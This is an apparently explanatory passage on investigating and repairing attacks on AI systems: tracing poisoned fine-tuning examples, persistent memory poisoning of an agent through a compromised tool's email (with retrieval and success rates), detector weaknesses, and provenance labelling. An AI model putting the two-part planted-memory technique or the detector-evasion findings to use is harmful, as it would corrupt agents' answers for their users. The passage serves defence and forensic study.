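The investigator wants to know which training examples, if removed, would have prevented the failure. Retraining without each example in turn would test them individually, but a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples would need 6,000 training runs. If only one example is responsible, repeated halving finds it in at most 13 runs. The investigator retrains without half of the examples, checks whether the failure disappears, and continues with the half that contains the cause.

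Halving doesn't work when an attacker has planted more examples than necessary. For example, if any five of ten poisoned examples are enough to cause the failure, and five fall in each half, the failure remains whichever half the investigator leaves out. The investigator can instead group examples that change the weights in similar ways, because poisoned examples with the same purpose may end up together. They can then estimate what the model would do without each group and set aside the groups that make no difference.

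This kind of work is called poison forensics. *UTrace* (2024), which cites earlier work on tracing poisoned data in neural networks, applies it to private collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their raw data. An investigator may be unable to read the training examples and may only be able to identify the participant who supplied them.

Tracing can show which data influenced a failure, but not whether anyone meant harm. It also finds nothing if an attacker edited the weights directly, because there are no poisoned examples to trace. Comparing the model file's cryptographic hash with one recorded at the end of training would reveal that the file had changed.

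### Repairing what the attack left behind

Closing the route an attacker used doesn't undo the attack's effects. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised tool that returns an email containing hostile text, which the agent saves to memory. Repairing the tool stops new hostile emails, but the saved text continues to affect answers on its subject. This case is an illustration, and the paper's measurements come from attacks in which the attacker sent the agent a single message.

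The planted text had two parts, one to make the agent retrieve it for questions on a chosen subject and one to force a fixed answer. In tests with the memory system MemoryOS and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent retrieved the text for 46.5% of questions on average. When it did, it gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded for 35.6% of questions.

The effect weakened with time but didn't disappear. On average, the agent retrieved the planted text for 61.4% of first questions on the subject and 35.4% of the first 50. The conditions favoured persistence, because the researchers added only conversations about other subjects after the attack. The attacker also had full access to the model's weights when preparing the text, and text prepared for one family of models usually failed on another.

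Three common detectors for filtering out such entries lowered the attack's overall success rate only from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A fourth, which rejects text to which a small language model assigns a low probability, stopped the attack completely but also rejected 71.8% of harmless entries.

A better way to clean up is to use records of where each entry came from. If the company knows when the tool was compromised and which entries came from it, it can remove or review all of them, however innocent they look. It also has to trace anything the agent made from them, such as summaries and new entries. This works only if the record of origin survives when text moves into memory. Ahad and colleagues found that FIDES, a system that labels data by trustworthiness, lost a document's label in 101 of 110 tests when the agent saved the document in one session and retrieved it in another.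 Their own system blocked 107 of the 110 attacks because it stored the label with the entry.

Other routes leave different damage behind. A malicious plugin may have changed settings or copied passwords, so uninstalling it isn't enough. A poisoned model may have passed its fault to models that other developers built from it. If a false memory caused the failure but the company blames the model and retrains it, the memory remains and the failure comes back.

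The company should then give an isolated copy of the repaired assistant the same request that triggered the failure. For the poisoned memory, that means asking it to send the salaries to payroll. Asking it to summarise the morning's mail wouldn't test the repair, because that would work whether or not the false address was still there.
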